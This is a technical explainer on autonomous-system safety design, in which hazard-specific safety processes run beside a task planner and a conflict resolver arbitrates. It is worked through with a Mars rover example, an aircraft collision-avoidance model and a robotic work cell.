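# Safety processes that run beside a task planner, with a conflict resolver choosing between them

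## What the arrangement is and why one model is not enough

An autonomous system can divide its decisions among processes that run at the same time. A task process plans and acts to complete the assigned task. Beside it run safety processes, each of which monitors one hazard and recommends how to handle it. A conflict resolver turns these recommendations into the single action that the system executes. Justin Svegliato, Connor Basich, Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed this design in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022). According to the abstract, they applied it to planetary rover exploration and tested it in simulation.

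Suppose a rover has to reach a rock thirty metres away, with a crevice close to the direct line and a dust storm approaching. Terrain and weather have both ended rovers' travels on Mars. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* recounts that Spirit got permanently stuck in soft sand in 2009, and that a planet-wide dust storm forced Opportunity into hibernation about seven months before NASA declared that mission over in 2019.

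Each decision cycle starts with the rover's instruments measuring its position, its distance from the edge of the crevice (two metres, say) and the amount of dust in the air. Each process uses the measurements its model needs to produce a recommendation. The task process recommends driving straight on, the shortest way to the rock. The crevice process recommends bearing left, away from the edge. The storm front is still far off, so the storm process rates every driving action equally. The conflict resolver compares the recommendations and picks the left turn, which removes the danger and lengthens the drive by a few seconds. The rover turns, and the next cycle begins with a new observation. The task process does not have to replan after the detour because it already has an action for every position on its map.

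In a later cycle, when the front arrives, the storm process may recommend stopping to fold the instruments away while the crevice process recommends moving off crumbling ground. The rover cannot do both, so the conflict resolver chooses between them using a rule called the arbitration rule.

### The model inside each process

Each process needs some method of working out what to recommend. The usual one starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts under uncertainty:

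M = ⟨S, A, T, C⟩

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s, a) the cost of taking a in s. The next state depends only on the present state and action. Some writers maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. When the robot tries to move east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays in place with probability 0.4.

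A policy assigns an action to each state:

π : S → A

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a broader definition, in which the choice of action can depend on the whole history and on chance. But one fixed action per state is enough to reach a target with the highest probability or at the lowest expected cost.

The action value is the expected total cost of taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards:

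Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · Q(s′, π(s′))

The value is zero at the goal. Action values carry more information than a recommendation alone. If driving straight on has a value of 300 seconds and bearing left 306, the detour adds six seconds to the task, and a conflict resolver can take that into account.

Value iteration is the most common way to find the best policy. It starts with a guess V₀ at the remaining cost from each state, often zero everywhere, and improves the guess in repeated sweeps:

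Vₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · Vₖ(s′) ]

If the grid robot's goal is the eastern cell, each attempt costs 1 and moving east is the only action, the successive estimates are 0, 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624. They approach 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is the expected number of attempts. Once the estimates settle, in each state the best policy takes the action with the lowest expected total cost.

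Hazards are hard to represent in this scheme. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the standard conditions for problems of reaching a goal at least cost. Some policy must reach the goal from every state with probability 1, and any policy that may fail to reach it must have infinite cost. A rover at the bottom of a crevice has no policy that reaches the rock. The designer must therefore either end the run there with a finite penalty, which requires guessing how many seconds of driving a lost rover is worth, or leave the crevice out of the task model and handle it elsewhere.

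Often the agent cannot observe the state directly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states that it updates after each observation.

### Why designers split the model, and what they lose

In principle, one joint model could contain the rover's task and every hazard, including the rock, the crevice and the storm. Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask the right sort of question about their grid robot when they ask for the maximum probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazardous cell. A joint model can answer such questions for the rover too. It also yields a single policy, so no conflict resolver is needed.

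The trouble is its size. A joint state has to fix the rover's situation in the task and, at the same time, its situation with respect to every hazard, so the counts multiply. Separate models only add. For a task with 10,000 states and hazards of 50 states each, the figures are these:

| Hazards | States in a joint model | States in separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 10,050 |
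| 2 | 25 million | 10,100 |
| 3 | 1.25 billion | 10,150 |
| 4 | 62.5 billion | 10,200 |

With three hazards, a table holding one eight-byte number per state takes 10 gigabytes for the joint model and about 81 kilobytes for the separate models. Value iteration goes through the whole table on every sweep. The work of solving an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of hazards.

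These products are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a joint model is impractical. If the task and the crevice both depend on the rover's position, a joint model needs that variable only once. Some algorithms also don't visit every state. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), report a search method for problems with several ranked costs that finds optimal policies while skipping a large portion of the states. With one or two small hazards, a joint model may well be the better choice.

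Splitting the model also makes it easier to extend. To add a hazard to a joint model, engineers must extend the model and solve all of it again. With separate safety processes, they build and solve one small model and leave the others unchanged, though they must still check how the conflict resolver handles the new process. This matters because no one lists every hazard at the start. The motive given in the 2022 abstract is that experts cannot guarantee safety in every scenario, even when they specify decision models carefully. With either design, a hazard that nobody has modeled is not monitored.

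The split leaves out interactions between hazards. Suppose that near the edge of the crevice the rover slips in with probability 0.01 in clear air and 0.2 in thick dust, which hides the edge from its cameras, and that thick dust is present one hour in twenty. The crevice process has no variable for dust, so its model contains the average, about 0.02. That figure is right over a year but ten times too low during a storm. The storm process has no variable for the crevice, so it may recommend driving quickly along the edge to reach shelter. Each model can be accurate about its own hazard while the two together lead the rover into the crevice. Engineers know this pattern from other systems, and *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, lists unanticipated interactions between components that each work as specified among the common causes of accidents.

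A designer who foresees this interaction can fix it by giving the crevice model a second variable with the values "clear" and "dusty". This raises the crevice model from 50 states to 100, and the whole system only from 10,150 to 10,200. Interactions that nobody foresees remain unfixed.

The split also separates the task from the hazards. Suppose one route to the rock takes 300 seconds and runs along the crevice, while another takes 320 seconds over open ground. A task process whose model omits the crevice picks the first. If the crevice process then forces ten detours of six seconds each, the drive takes 360 seconds. A planner with a joint model would have chosen the open ground from the start. The longer drive is still safe, but a system with separate models can keep correcting a plan it should have replaced.

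### Reasoning about which process has control

The word "metareasoning" in the title of the 2022 paper means reasoning about which reasoning process should have control. *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* glosses it as "thinking about thinking". Older work mostly asks how long a single planner should go on planning. Lin has a Mars rover of its own, with a sandstorm approaching. More computation gives the rover a better plan, but it also drains power, and the storm does not wait. At each step the rover can follow its current policy or stand still and compute, and Lin defines the value of computation as the difference between the two action values:

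VOC(s) = Q(s, act) − Q(s, compute)

Since Q measures cost, the rover should keep computing while the value of computation is positive. If acting now has an expected cost of 50 and another round of computing lowers it to 47, that value is 3.

The same reasoning applies to choosing among several solvers. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) describes a module that receives a fast solver's proposed decision and the solver's confidence in it. The module accepts the proposal unless the improvement expected from a slower solver outweighs the extra resources needed to run it. When to compute is still being studied, and Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, train an agent to learn when, where and how to do it.

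Once all of its processes have delivered their recommendations, a conflict resolver chooses which one the rover will carry out. This differs from the choice between computing and acting, but one of Lin's results still applies. Choosing between computing and acting is itself a computation that takes time, so the agent would also have to decide how long to spend on that choice, and so on without end. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical and turns to approximations. For a rover two metres from an edge, this is a good argument for solving the models in advance and keeping the resolver's rule simple.

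### From suspending the planner to running beside it

The same group published a predecessor to the 2022 design in 2019. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, describes what they call an introspective autonomous system. It has a regular process for the task and a set of exception handlers, each with a model of one kind of trouble. In their example, a self-driving car, the regular process navigates as if the road were clear, and the handlers deal with three kinds of obstacle: static ones that stay stopped; dynamic ones that stop and go, such as garbage trucks; and erratic ones that behave unpredictably, such as animals. When the system infers that something has gone wrong, it suspends the regular process and runs a handler.

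The car cannot directly observe which kind of obstacle it has met, if any, so it maintains a belief over normal operation and the possible exceptions. Each process returns a signal when it stops running, for instance that an obstacle is moving, and the system uses the signal to update its belief. Suppose the belief is 0.7 for a clear road and 0.1 each for a static, dynamic and erratic obstacle, and the probability of the signal "moving" is 0.05 on a clear road, 0.05 for a static obstacle, 0.6 for a dynamic one and 0.8 for an erratic one. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.19 for a clear road, 0.03 for static, 0.33 for dynamic and 0.44 for erratic. The car now has good reason to think that something is in the way, but the belief is still too spread out to favor one handler strongly.

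The system's policy divides the space of all such beliefs into regions and assigns an action to each. Typically it assigns a large region to the regular process and a small one to each handler. In doubtful cases like the one above, the car can also wait or edge forward to gather information, or hand control to the driver. The driver is the default handler for any obstacle that has no handler of its own, so the car depends on the driver less as engineers add handlers.

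The upper level of this system does not reason about the inner workings of a process. Four profiles summarise each process for it:

- The transition profile gives the probabilities of the ordinary states in which the system may end up after running the process.
- The exception profile gives the probability of each exception being present afterwards.
- The cost profile gives the expected cost of the run.
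- The indicator profile gives the probability of each signal that the process may return.

With these profiles, an entire handler becomes a single action in a small POMDP. A handler's model has 40 states (five positions of the car relative to the obstacle, each of two lanes open or closed, and the obstacle blocking or not). Joining three such models to a map of 30 intersections gives 30 × 40³, or 1.92 million states, which Svegliato and colleagues judge too many even for state-of-the-art solvers. Their judgement depends on the problem being partially observable, because value iteration routinely handles an ordinary MDP of that size. The upper level of their car needs only 16 states (four lengths of waiting time for each of four exceptions) and seven actions.

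Their central definition is robustness. A handler is strong if it is certain to resolve its exception from every state, conditionally strong if it is certain to do so from some states, and weak otherwise. The system is robust if every exception that may arise in any state has a strong or conditionally strong handler that is certain to resolve it. The definition covers only automated handlers, so the driver does not count.

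Svegliato and colleagues prove that their car is robust, but the result depends heavily on the model. Their proof sketch relies on the car being able to stop and wait until the obstacle clears. They describe a static obstacle as one that remains stopped permanently, so the argument works only because the handler's model gives even a parked car some chance of moving off. Their definition of robustness also requires only that a suitable handler exists, so a car that mistakes an erratic obstacle for a static one can run the wrong handler and still satisfy the definition.

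Suspending the planner can delay the system's response to a new event, because the system reconsiders only after the regular process has run for a fixed period or a handler has terminated. If a child steps into the road while the car is passing a garbage truck, the upper level does not choose again until the passing manoeuvre is over. The system's state also contains exactly one exception at a time, so the truck and the child together would need a separate entry and handler. Svegliato and colleagues leave interacting concurrent exceptions to future work.

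The 2022 system runs its safety processes in parallel with the task process, so two hazards can both produce recommendations in the same cycle. Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, describes it as continuous monitoring of the task process, which detects safety violations and finds an action that recovers from them quickly with as little interference as possible. Recommendations can now conflict, which could not happen in the older design because only one process ran at a time. The conflict resolver therefore needs common measures for comparing a crevice with a storm, and either hazard with a delay. The 2022 abstract gives two measures, the severity of the safety concerns (how bad the outcomes are) and the interference to the task (how far a safety recommendation slows or changes it).

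## Turning a hazard into a safety process

A conflict resolver can compare a crevice with a storm only if the safety processes supply figures for severity and interference, so an engineer has to build both into each process's model. The abstract of the 2022 paper, on the research page of the group at UMass (the University of Massachusetts), mentions a formal definition of the whole system and a recommendation algorithm for a safety process, but it does not rank severity and interference. The generic version below uses standard MDP parts and puts severity first; the paper's own definition and algorithm may differ from it.

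The engineer picks the hazard, chooses its state variables, sets severity levels, lists what the process may change, estimates transition probabilities, defines interference, solves the model and decides what the process should output. Researchers have followed much the same steps for hazards on Earth. *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) models the danger of a mid-air collision. Its system tracks one approaching aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models a manufacturing cell at a UK company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts.

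Neither design has a conflict resolver. The aircraft system handles a single hazard while a human pilot flies the route, and the work-cell model puts the manufacturing process and all its hazards into one joint MDP. Both still required decisions about what counts as danger, what the system may do about it and how bad a false alarm is.

### Choosing the hazard and its states

A safety process should watch for what Gleirscher and Calinescu call latent causes, which are situations that still leave enough time or other resources to prevent an accident. In their cell, the accidents are a harsh collision between the arm and the operator, a lighter touch, and injury from welding sparks. One latent cause is that the operator stands close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are working. Another is that the operator and the robot are using the workbench at the same time. For the rover, the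 latent cause to watch for is ground ahead that may contain a crevice, since no action helps once the rover has fallen in.

In the work-cell model, every hazard passes through phases. It is inactive until the operator steps up to the welding spot, then active, then mitigated once the controller has switched off the welder and stopped the robot. It becomes inactive again after the operator has left and a reset procedure has run. Gleirscher and Calinescu add a phase for the accident itself and one for a hazard that is present but undetected, for example because the range finder is faulty. Leaving out that last phase means assuming that the sensors never miss anything. The return to normal operation also needs modeling, since a process that can stop a robot but has no rule for releasing it will eventually leave it idle.

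The joint model can also express how hazards combine. For example, a harsh collision requires two of three listed latent causes, while a touch requires only one. Separate safety processes would need shared variables to represent "two of three". But the joint model can grow large, since seven critical events with three phases each allow up to 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, not counting people's positions.

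A variable belongs in the hazard's model if it changes the chance of harm or the effect of an available action. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe vertical motion with four variables:

- the altitude of the intruding aircraft relative to the system's own aircraft
- the vertical rate of the system's own aircraft
- the vertical rate of the intruder
- the state of the current advisory, meaning which instruction is active and how long the pilot will take to carry it out

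The model's state has to include the advisory, which is easy to leave out because it is not a physical quantity. The pilot needs five seconds to start responding, so the aircraft's motion now may depend on an advisory issued several seconds ago, and an MDP keeps no record of earlier steps.

Continuous quantities also have to be divided into steps. The aircraft model has a grid line every 100 feet of relative altitude from −1,000 to 1,000, and every 250 feet per minute of vertical rate from −2,500 to 2,500. Each of the three variables therefore has 21 values, which gives 9,261 combinations. The full model has 213 thousand states, which implies about 23 advisory states. Finer steps would represent the encounter more accurately, but halving all three step sizes would make the table nearly eight times as large.

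A crevice process can be much smaller. It needs the probability that the next stretch contains a crevice, the rover's speed and current route, and a state for having fallen in, but not the position of the rock the rover is trying to reach.

### Setting severity levels

A severity scale puts the possible outcomes in order. For the crevice an engineer might use four levels:

| Level | Outcome |
|---|---|
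| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | A wheel slips at the rim and the rover backs out by itself |
| 2 | The rover is stuck until operators on Earth free it |
| 3 | The rover is lost |

The severity numbers are only ranks, so multiplying them by probabilities can mislead. Nothing in the table makes losing the rover three times as bad as a slipping wheel. Gleirscher and Calinescu give the operator's closeness to the active welder a severity of 5 and a 0.2 probability of a mishap if the sensors miss the hazard or the controller does not respond in time. Multiplying these gives an expected severity of 1, the same as for a hazard with severity 2 and a probability of 0.5. If level 5 meant death and level 2 a bruise, hardly anyone would treat the two hazards as equally serious.

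One way around this is to compare probabilities one level of harm at a time, starting with the worst. The process first finds the actions with the lowest probability of losing the rover, and compares lesser harms only if several actions tie. The engineer doesn't have to decide how many stuck wheels are as bad as a lost rover. However, a tiny difference in the probability of the worst harm overrides any difference in lesser ones. Suppose one action has a 0.0010 chance of losing the rover and a 0.30 chance of getting it stuck, while another has a 0.0011 chance of losing it and no chance of getting it stuck. A strict comparison picks the first action because of a difference of 0.0001, though no estimate of crevice risk can be nearly that precise. The engineer can fix this by treating differences below some tolerance as ties.

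The aircraft model instead puts everything on one numerical scale of costs. A conflict, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the intruder, costs 1. Issuing an alert costs 0.001, strengthening an advisory 0.009, and reversing it between climb and descend 0.01. Leaving later costs aside, an alert is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a conflict by more than 0.001. An advantage of making the weights explicit is that anyone can read them and object to them. However, the scale is coarse, because passing at 90 feet costs as much as a collision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos took this definition of a conflict from earlier studies of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large transport aircraft worldwide have to carry.

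### Listing what the process may change

A safety process can replace the task's action or only change a parameter, such as speed. The company's work cell used the crudest form of replacement, an emergency stop that two sensors triggered if a person approached the welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were active. The controller of Gleirscher and Calinescu has more options because the standard ISO 15066 describes several safety modes for robots that work near people. If the operator comes to the bench while the robot is bringing a workpiece, the robot limits its power and force and continues. If the robot and the operator are both using the bench, the robot stops but stays powered. If the operator enters the safeguarded area, the welder switches off and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance.

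Changing a parameter usually interferes less, because the task process keeps its plan and only carries it out more slowly or gently. Parameters from different processes are also easier to combine. If one process limits the speed to 8 centimetres per second and another limits it to 5, the rover can satisfy both by driving at 5. Directions can't be combined this way, because averaging a path to the left of a boulder with a path to the right would steer the rover into the boulder.

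The list has to include "no change", or the process will interfere even when nothing is wrong. The list also limits how good the recommendation can be. The aircraft system can instruct the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and can later strengthen, weaken, reverse or end that instruction. It cannot recommend a turn, even in an encounter where turning would be better.

### Estimating the probabilities

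Some probabilities come from records. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) takes the average distance between rover faults from earlier studies of Mars mission data and assumes that the number of faults on a drive follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. With an average of D metres between faults, the probability of at least one fault in d metres is

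P(fault) = 1 − e^(−d/D)

If a rover's faults follow a Poisson distribution and average one every 10 kilometres, the probability of a fault in a 100-metre drive is about 0.01. The distribution has no upper limit on the number of faults, so every drive has some small probability of a run of faults bad enough to break any fixed safety limit. A process that uses such a model therefore cannot guarantee that a drive is safe and can only report the probability of failure.

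The engineer has to make assumptions about other quantities. In the aircraft model, a pilot who receives a first advisory waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. For later advisories, the delay is three seconds and the acceleration is a third of g. A pilot without an advisory and the pilot of the intruding aircraft both accelerate at random, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. These assumptions affect how the finished system behaves. It issues no first advisory when five seconds or less remain before the aircraft come close horizontally, because the pilot in the model cannot respond in time. A real pilot who responds in three seconds would have benefited from an advisory then.

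Accidents are rare, so there is often little direct data on how likely they are. If rovers have crossed similar ground a hundred times without a fall, the true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Breaking the risk into factors helps, because engineers can estimate each one separately. They can judge from images how often a dark line on the ground is a crevice, and measure in a test yard how often a rover falls in when it meets one at a given speed. An error in either estimate carries over into the recommendation.

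### Defining interference

When the task process has action values, interference has a natural definition. It is the extra expected cost to the task of taking an action instead of the best one:

I(s, a) = Q(s, a) − minᵦ Q(s, b)

Here s is a state of the task and b ranges over all the task's actions. Bearing left adds six seconds to the rover's drive, so that action has an interference of six seconds. The action that the task process would have chosen has an interference of zero.

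This measures the time lost by departing from the plan once, assuming the task process controls the rover afterwards. If the crevice process keeps forcing detours, no single figure gives the total time the rover will lose.

If the task planner does not expose action values, the engineer needs a substitute measure of interference, such as the percentage by which a recommendation cuts the speed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had no model of the flight's purpose, so they used fixed penalties for alerts, strengthenings and reversals. They also gave the system a reward of 0.0001 for every time step in which it was not alerting. Without a reward like this, the system might not end an advisory after the danger has passed.

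### Solving the model and making a recommendation

The engineer now has all the parts of a safety process:

H = ⟨S, A, T, L, I⟩

S is the set of hazard states, A the set of changes the process may recommend, T the transition probabilities, L the function that gives each state its severity level, and I the interference.

Solving the model means finding the risk of every action in every state. For a single kind of accident, let Rₖ(s, a) be the probability of an accident within k steps if the system takes action a now and the least risky action at every later step. Value iteration works here as it does for costs:

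Rₖ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · minᵦ Rₖ₋₁(s′, b)

The risk is 1 in any state where the accident has already happened. In every other state it is 0 when no steps remain. An engineer can do all of this before the mission and store the results in a table, so that during operation the process only needs to look them up. In each cycle it does the following:

1. Read the sensors and determine the current state.
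2. Look up the risk of every action at the worst severity level.
3. Find the lowest of these risks, and drop every action that exceeds it by more than the tolerance.
4. Do the same with the remaining actions for each lower severity level in turn.
5. Among the actions that are left, choose the one with the least interference.
6. Output this action, together with whatever other figures the conflict resolver needs.

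For line 4 to be correct, the stored risks at the lower levels must be calculated with later steps also limited to actions that survived at the higher levels. Otherwise those risks would depend on a future action that the process will not take.

This scheme puts safety first and uses interference only to break ties, but most of the time all the actions are tied. When the nearest storm is a thousand kilometres away, every action has the same storm risk, practically zero, so line 5 selects "no change". Without that line, the storm process could just as well select "stop" under a clear sky, since stopping is as safe as any other action.

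Putting the task first can also be reasonable when the side effect is minor, such as scuffed paint. On the same UMass page, the abstract of *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* describes an agent that ranks its task above avoiding side effects. A slack parameter limits how much expected task reward the agent may give up to avoid them. In another study on the page, 183 survey participants were willing to tolerate side effects that were not critical to safety. A rover near a crevice, however, should be allowed to give up more than a small, fixed amount of task time to avoid falling in.

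The aircraft problem was too big for a single table. Horizontal motion adds three variables to the four vertical ones, and a table for all seven would need more than a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos noticed that their system controls only vertical motion, so they solved two smaller problems instead. One gives the cost Jₖ of each advisory if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly k steps. The other gives the probability Dₖ that this will happen in exactly k steps. During flight the system combines them:

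J(a) = Σₖ Dₖ · Jₖ(a)

The last term covers encounters where the aircraft do not come close within the planning horizon of 39 steps. Suppose the probability of coming close in 20 steps is 0.3, and otherwise the aircraft stay apart. If climbing has a cost of 0.010 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, its average cost is 0.3 × 0.010 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0037. If doing nothing has costs of 0.050 and 0 in the same two cases, its average cost is 0.015, so the system advises a climb.

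The two tables take up 500 megabytes, and the vertical problem took less than two minutes to solve on one processor core. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report that the system significantly outperformed TCAS in simulation, although only for a simplified problem with a single intruder that has no avoidance system. The method is approximate because each Jₖ is calculated as if k will be known when later advisories are chosen. A real system must keep estimating k, so the average can understate the true cost.

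The rover's storm process could use the same shortcut. The rover's actions don't affect when the storm front arrives, so one table could hold the arrival times and the other the penalty for being caught with the instruments folded or unfolded. The crevice process could not use it, because the rover's driving determines how close it comes to the edge.

### The crevice process in numbers

Suppose the rover comes to a stretch where a dark line crosses the direct route, and the crevice process puts the probability that the line is a crevice at 0.1. If it is one, the rover falls in with probability 0.2 at fast speed and 0.04 at slow speed. A detour has a crevice probability of 0.045, and the rover would drive it fast. The rover can also wait. Only one severity level is in play, the loss of the rover, so the risks are

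- fast on the direct route: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020
- slow on the direct route: 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004
- detour: 0.045 × 0.2 = 0.009
- wait: 0

Driving slowly on the direct route is less than half as risky as taking the detour, because the detour cuts the chance of meeting a crevice by a little more than half, while driving slowly cuts the chance of falling in by a factor of five. Driving the detour slowly would be safer than either, with a risk of 0.045 × 0.04 = 0.0018, but the process will never recommend it because it is not on the list of actions.

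With these numbers, the process recommends waiting because it is the only action with zero risk. Nothing has changed in the next cycle, so it recommends waiting again. A process based only on risk will keep the rover parked until its power runs out.

Looking further ahead shows what is wrong. Suppose an identical stretch follows, with its own dark line. If the rover drives fast now and slowly on the next stretch, the probability of losing it is

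0.020 + 0.980 × 0.004 = 0.0239

The factor 0.980 is included because the rover reaches the next stretch only if it survives this one. Driving both stretches slowly gives 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.004, or about 0.0080. Waiting first and then driving both slowly gives the same result, because waiting only postpones the risk. Waiting had looked risk-free because the calculation ended before the rover had crossed either stretch.

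Extending the horizon alone does not fix this, because waiting at every step still has a total risk of zero. The engineer has to add something that makes the rover cross eventually, such as a deadline, a penalty for each cycle spent waiting, or a limit below which the process treats risks as acceptable. This problem does not arise in the aircraft model because an aircraft cannot stop in the air to avoid a decision.

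Waiting sometimes reduces the risk. If the sun will be higher in an hour and the cameras will then show for certain whether the line is a crevice, the rover can drive straight on in the nine cases out of ten where it is not, and take the detour in the other. The risk on this stretch falls to 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009, less than a quarter of the risk of driving slowly now. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos likewise point out that aircraft systems that alert whenever the probability of conflict passes a threshold do not model the effects of delay, and that it is often better to see how an encounter develops before committing to a manoeuvre.

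The two-stretch calculation also assumes that the dark lines are independent. If they were parts of one long crack, either both would be crevices or neither would, and driving fast and then slowly would carry a risk of 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.96) = 0.0232. The difference is small here, but the model needs a variable linking the two stretches to calculate the risk correctly. If the rover meets a crevice on the first stretch and survives, the model should then predict another on the second.

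### What the process passes to the conflict resolver

The crevice process now has four risks, and the engineer must decide how much of this information the process should pass on. It can send one action, a set of permitted actions, a ranking, or the risk of every action.

| Output | What the crevice process sends | What the conflict resolver cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Wait | What to do if waiting is impossible |
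| Permitted actions, with a risk limit of 0.01 | Wait, slow, detour | Which permitted action is safest |
| Ranking | Wait, slow, detour, fast | How large the gaps are |
| Risk of every action | 0, 0.004, 0.009, 0.020 | How bad a fall is compared with other accidents |

Suppose a storm is close and the storm process rules out waiting. If the crevice process has sent the conflict resolver only "wait", the resolver has no information about the remaining three actions. It might choose the fast direct route, which is five times as risky as the slow one.

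With the permitted set, it would at least avoid the fast route, but it could not distinguish the slow route from the detour. Sets also fail abruptly. If the engineer had put the limit at 0.003, the crevice process would permit only waiting, the storm process would forbid waiting, and no action would remain.

A ranking would lead the conflict resolver to the slow route. But if the storm process also ranks the actions, and puts fast driving first because it gets the rover to shelter soonest, the two rankings disagree and don't contain the information needed to choose between them. The resolver can often choose by comparing the risks themselves. If the storm risk is 0.0010 when driving fast and 0.0015 when driving slowly, slowing down adds 0.0005 to the storm risk and takes 0.016 off the other risk. Since either accident would mean the loss of the rover, slow driving is clearly better.

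The aircraft system's lack of an advisory in the last five seconds is a more serious case. A conflict resolver that received only the system's preferred action would get "no advisory", just as it would in an empty sky. If it received the cost of every action, the costs would all be high and nearly equal, which means that the aircraft are in danger and this process has no useful action left. Another process, such as one that could turn the aircraft, might still have one.

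Risk figures are therefore the best output where an engineer can get them. The conflict resolver can derive a ranking or a preferred action from them, and also a permitted set if it has a risk limit, but it cannot recover the figures from any of these outputs. To supply risk figures, a process must evaluate every action that the conflict resolver may consider, including actions that other processes propose. A crevice process that evaluates only speeds would have to be extended to evaluate detours too. A light barrier that triggers an emergency stop cannot supply risk figures.

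The risk figures must also be comparable, so each process should report its risks over the same period as the others and separately for each severity level. A crevice risk of 0.0239 over two stretches cannot be compared directly with a storm risk of 0.01 over the next minute, and a 0.004 chance of losing the rover should not be treated the same as a 0.004 chance of a dusty lens.

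## Choosing the rule by which the conflict resolver decides

Suppose the rover is standing in front of the dark line again, and this time the storm front is close. The storm process rates the same four actions as the crevice process, and the task process adds the delay that each one causes:

| Action | Risk from the crevice | Risk from the storm | Delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on the direct route | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0 |
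| Slow on the direct route | 0.004 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Detour | 0.009 | 0.009 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.030 | 30 |

Both risks are probabilities of losing the rover over the same period. Driving fast gets the rover to shelter before the front arrives, while waiting leaves it in the open. For any two of these actions, each is worse than the other in at least one column, so the conflict resolver cannot discard any of them before it applies a rule. The common rules disagree about what to do:

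| Arbitration rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Smallest total risk | Slow |
| Smallest worst risk | Detour |
| Crevice risk first, storm risk only to break ties | Wait |
| Storm risk first, crevice risk only to break ties | Fast |
| Loss of the rover priced at 1,000 minutes of delay | Fast |
| Loss of the rover priced at 2,000 minutes of delay | Slow |
| Veto above 0.01, then shortest delay | Slow |
| Veto above 0.005 | Nothing left |
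| Rank votes from the two safety processes | Four-way tie |
| Rank votes from the safety processes and the task process | Fast |

Some rules need only one recommended action from each process, while others need the full table.

### Severity first, then interference

The conflict resolver that Svegliato and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses severity and interference. The algorithm below combines these two measures in a simple way, which may differ from the method in their paper.

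1. Collect the risk of every action from each safety process, separately for each severity level, and the interference of every action from the task process.
2. At each severity level, add up the risks of each action across the safety processes.
3. Working down from the worst level, drop every remaining action whose total exceeds the lowest one by more than a tolerance.
4. Execute the remaining action with the least interference.

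A single safety process can rank its own actions in the same way, and only the addition in line 2 is new:

R(a) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(a)

Here Rᵢ(a) is the risk that safety process i reports for action a. The total risks are 0.022 for fast, 0.014 for slow, 0.018 for the detour and 0.030 for waiting. With a tolerance of 0.005, only slow and the detour remain after line 3, and the resolver chooses slow because it takes ten minutes less. With a tolerance of 0.010, fast also remains, and the resolver chooses it. Widening the tolerance can therefore make the rover hurry past a possible crevice, so an engineer should keep the tolerance close to the actual error in the risk figures.

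The total is a sensible measure because, if the individual risks are right, it is never lower than the probability of losing the rover. If the two accidents are independent, the exact probability for slow driving is 1 − 0.996 × 0.990 = 0.01396, almost the same as the total of 0.014. If the accidents tend to happen together, the exact probability is lower.

Some designers prefer to look only at the worst risk of each action and make it as small as possible:

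a* = argminₐ maxᵢ Rᵢ(a)

This rule picks the detour, whose worst risk is 0.009. But the rover then faces two separate risks of 0.009, one from the crevice and one from the storm, and the rule counts only one of them. The detour would be safer than driving slowly only if the two risks overlapped a lot, with a probability of at least 0.004 that the crevice and the storm would both have destroyed the rover.

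Taking the highest risk makes sense when two processes monitor the same hazard. If one process estimates the crevice risk from camera images and another estimates it from radar, adding their estimates counts the crevice twice. The higher estimate is the cautious choice. A resolver can use both rules by taking the highest estimate within each group of processes that monitor the same hazard and adding the results across groups.

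### Ranking the processes or the actions

The oldest approach ranks the processes. The resolver goes down the list and executes the recommendation of the first process that has one:

a* = πₖ(s), where k is the highest-ranked process with a recommendation in state s

Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture builds this kind of precedence into a robot's wiring. It stacks layers of behavior, and one layer can suppress another's signal and substitute its own.

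A fixed ranking needs little information, since each process sends either one action or nothing. It is fast and easy to inspect, and it works even with a device as simple as a light barrier. It suits rare hazards whose response harms nothing else. For example, in a work cell where the robot can stop safely at any time, an emergency stop can rank above everything else.

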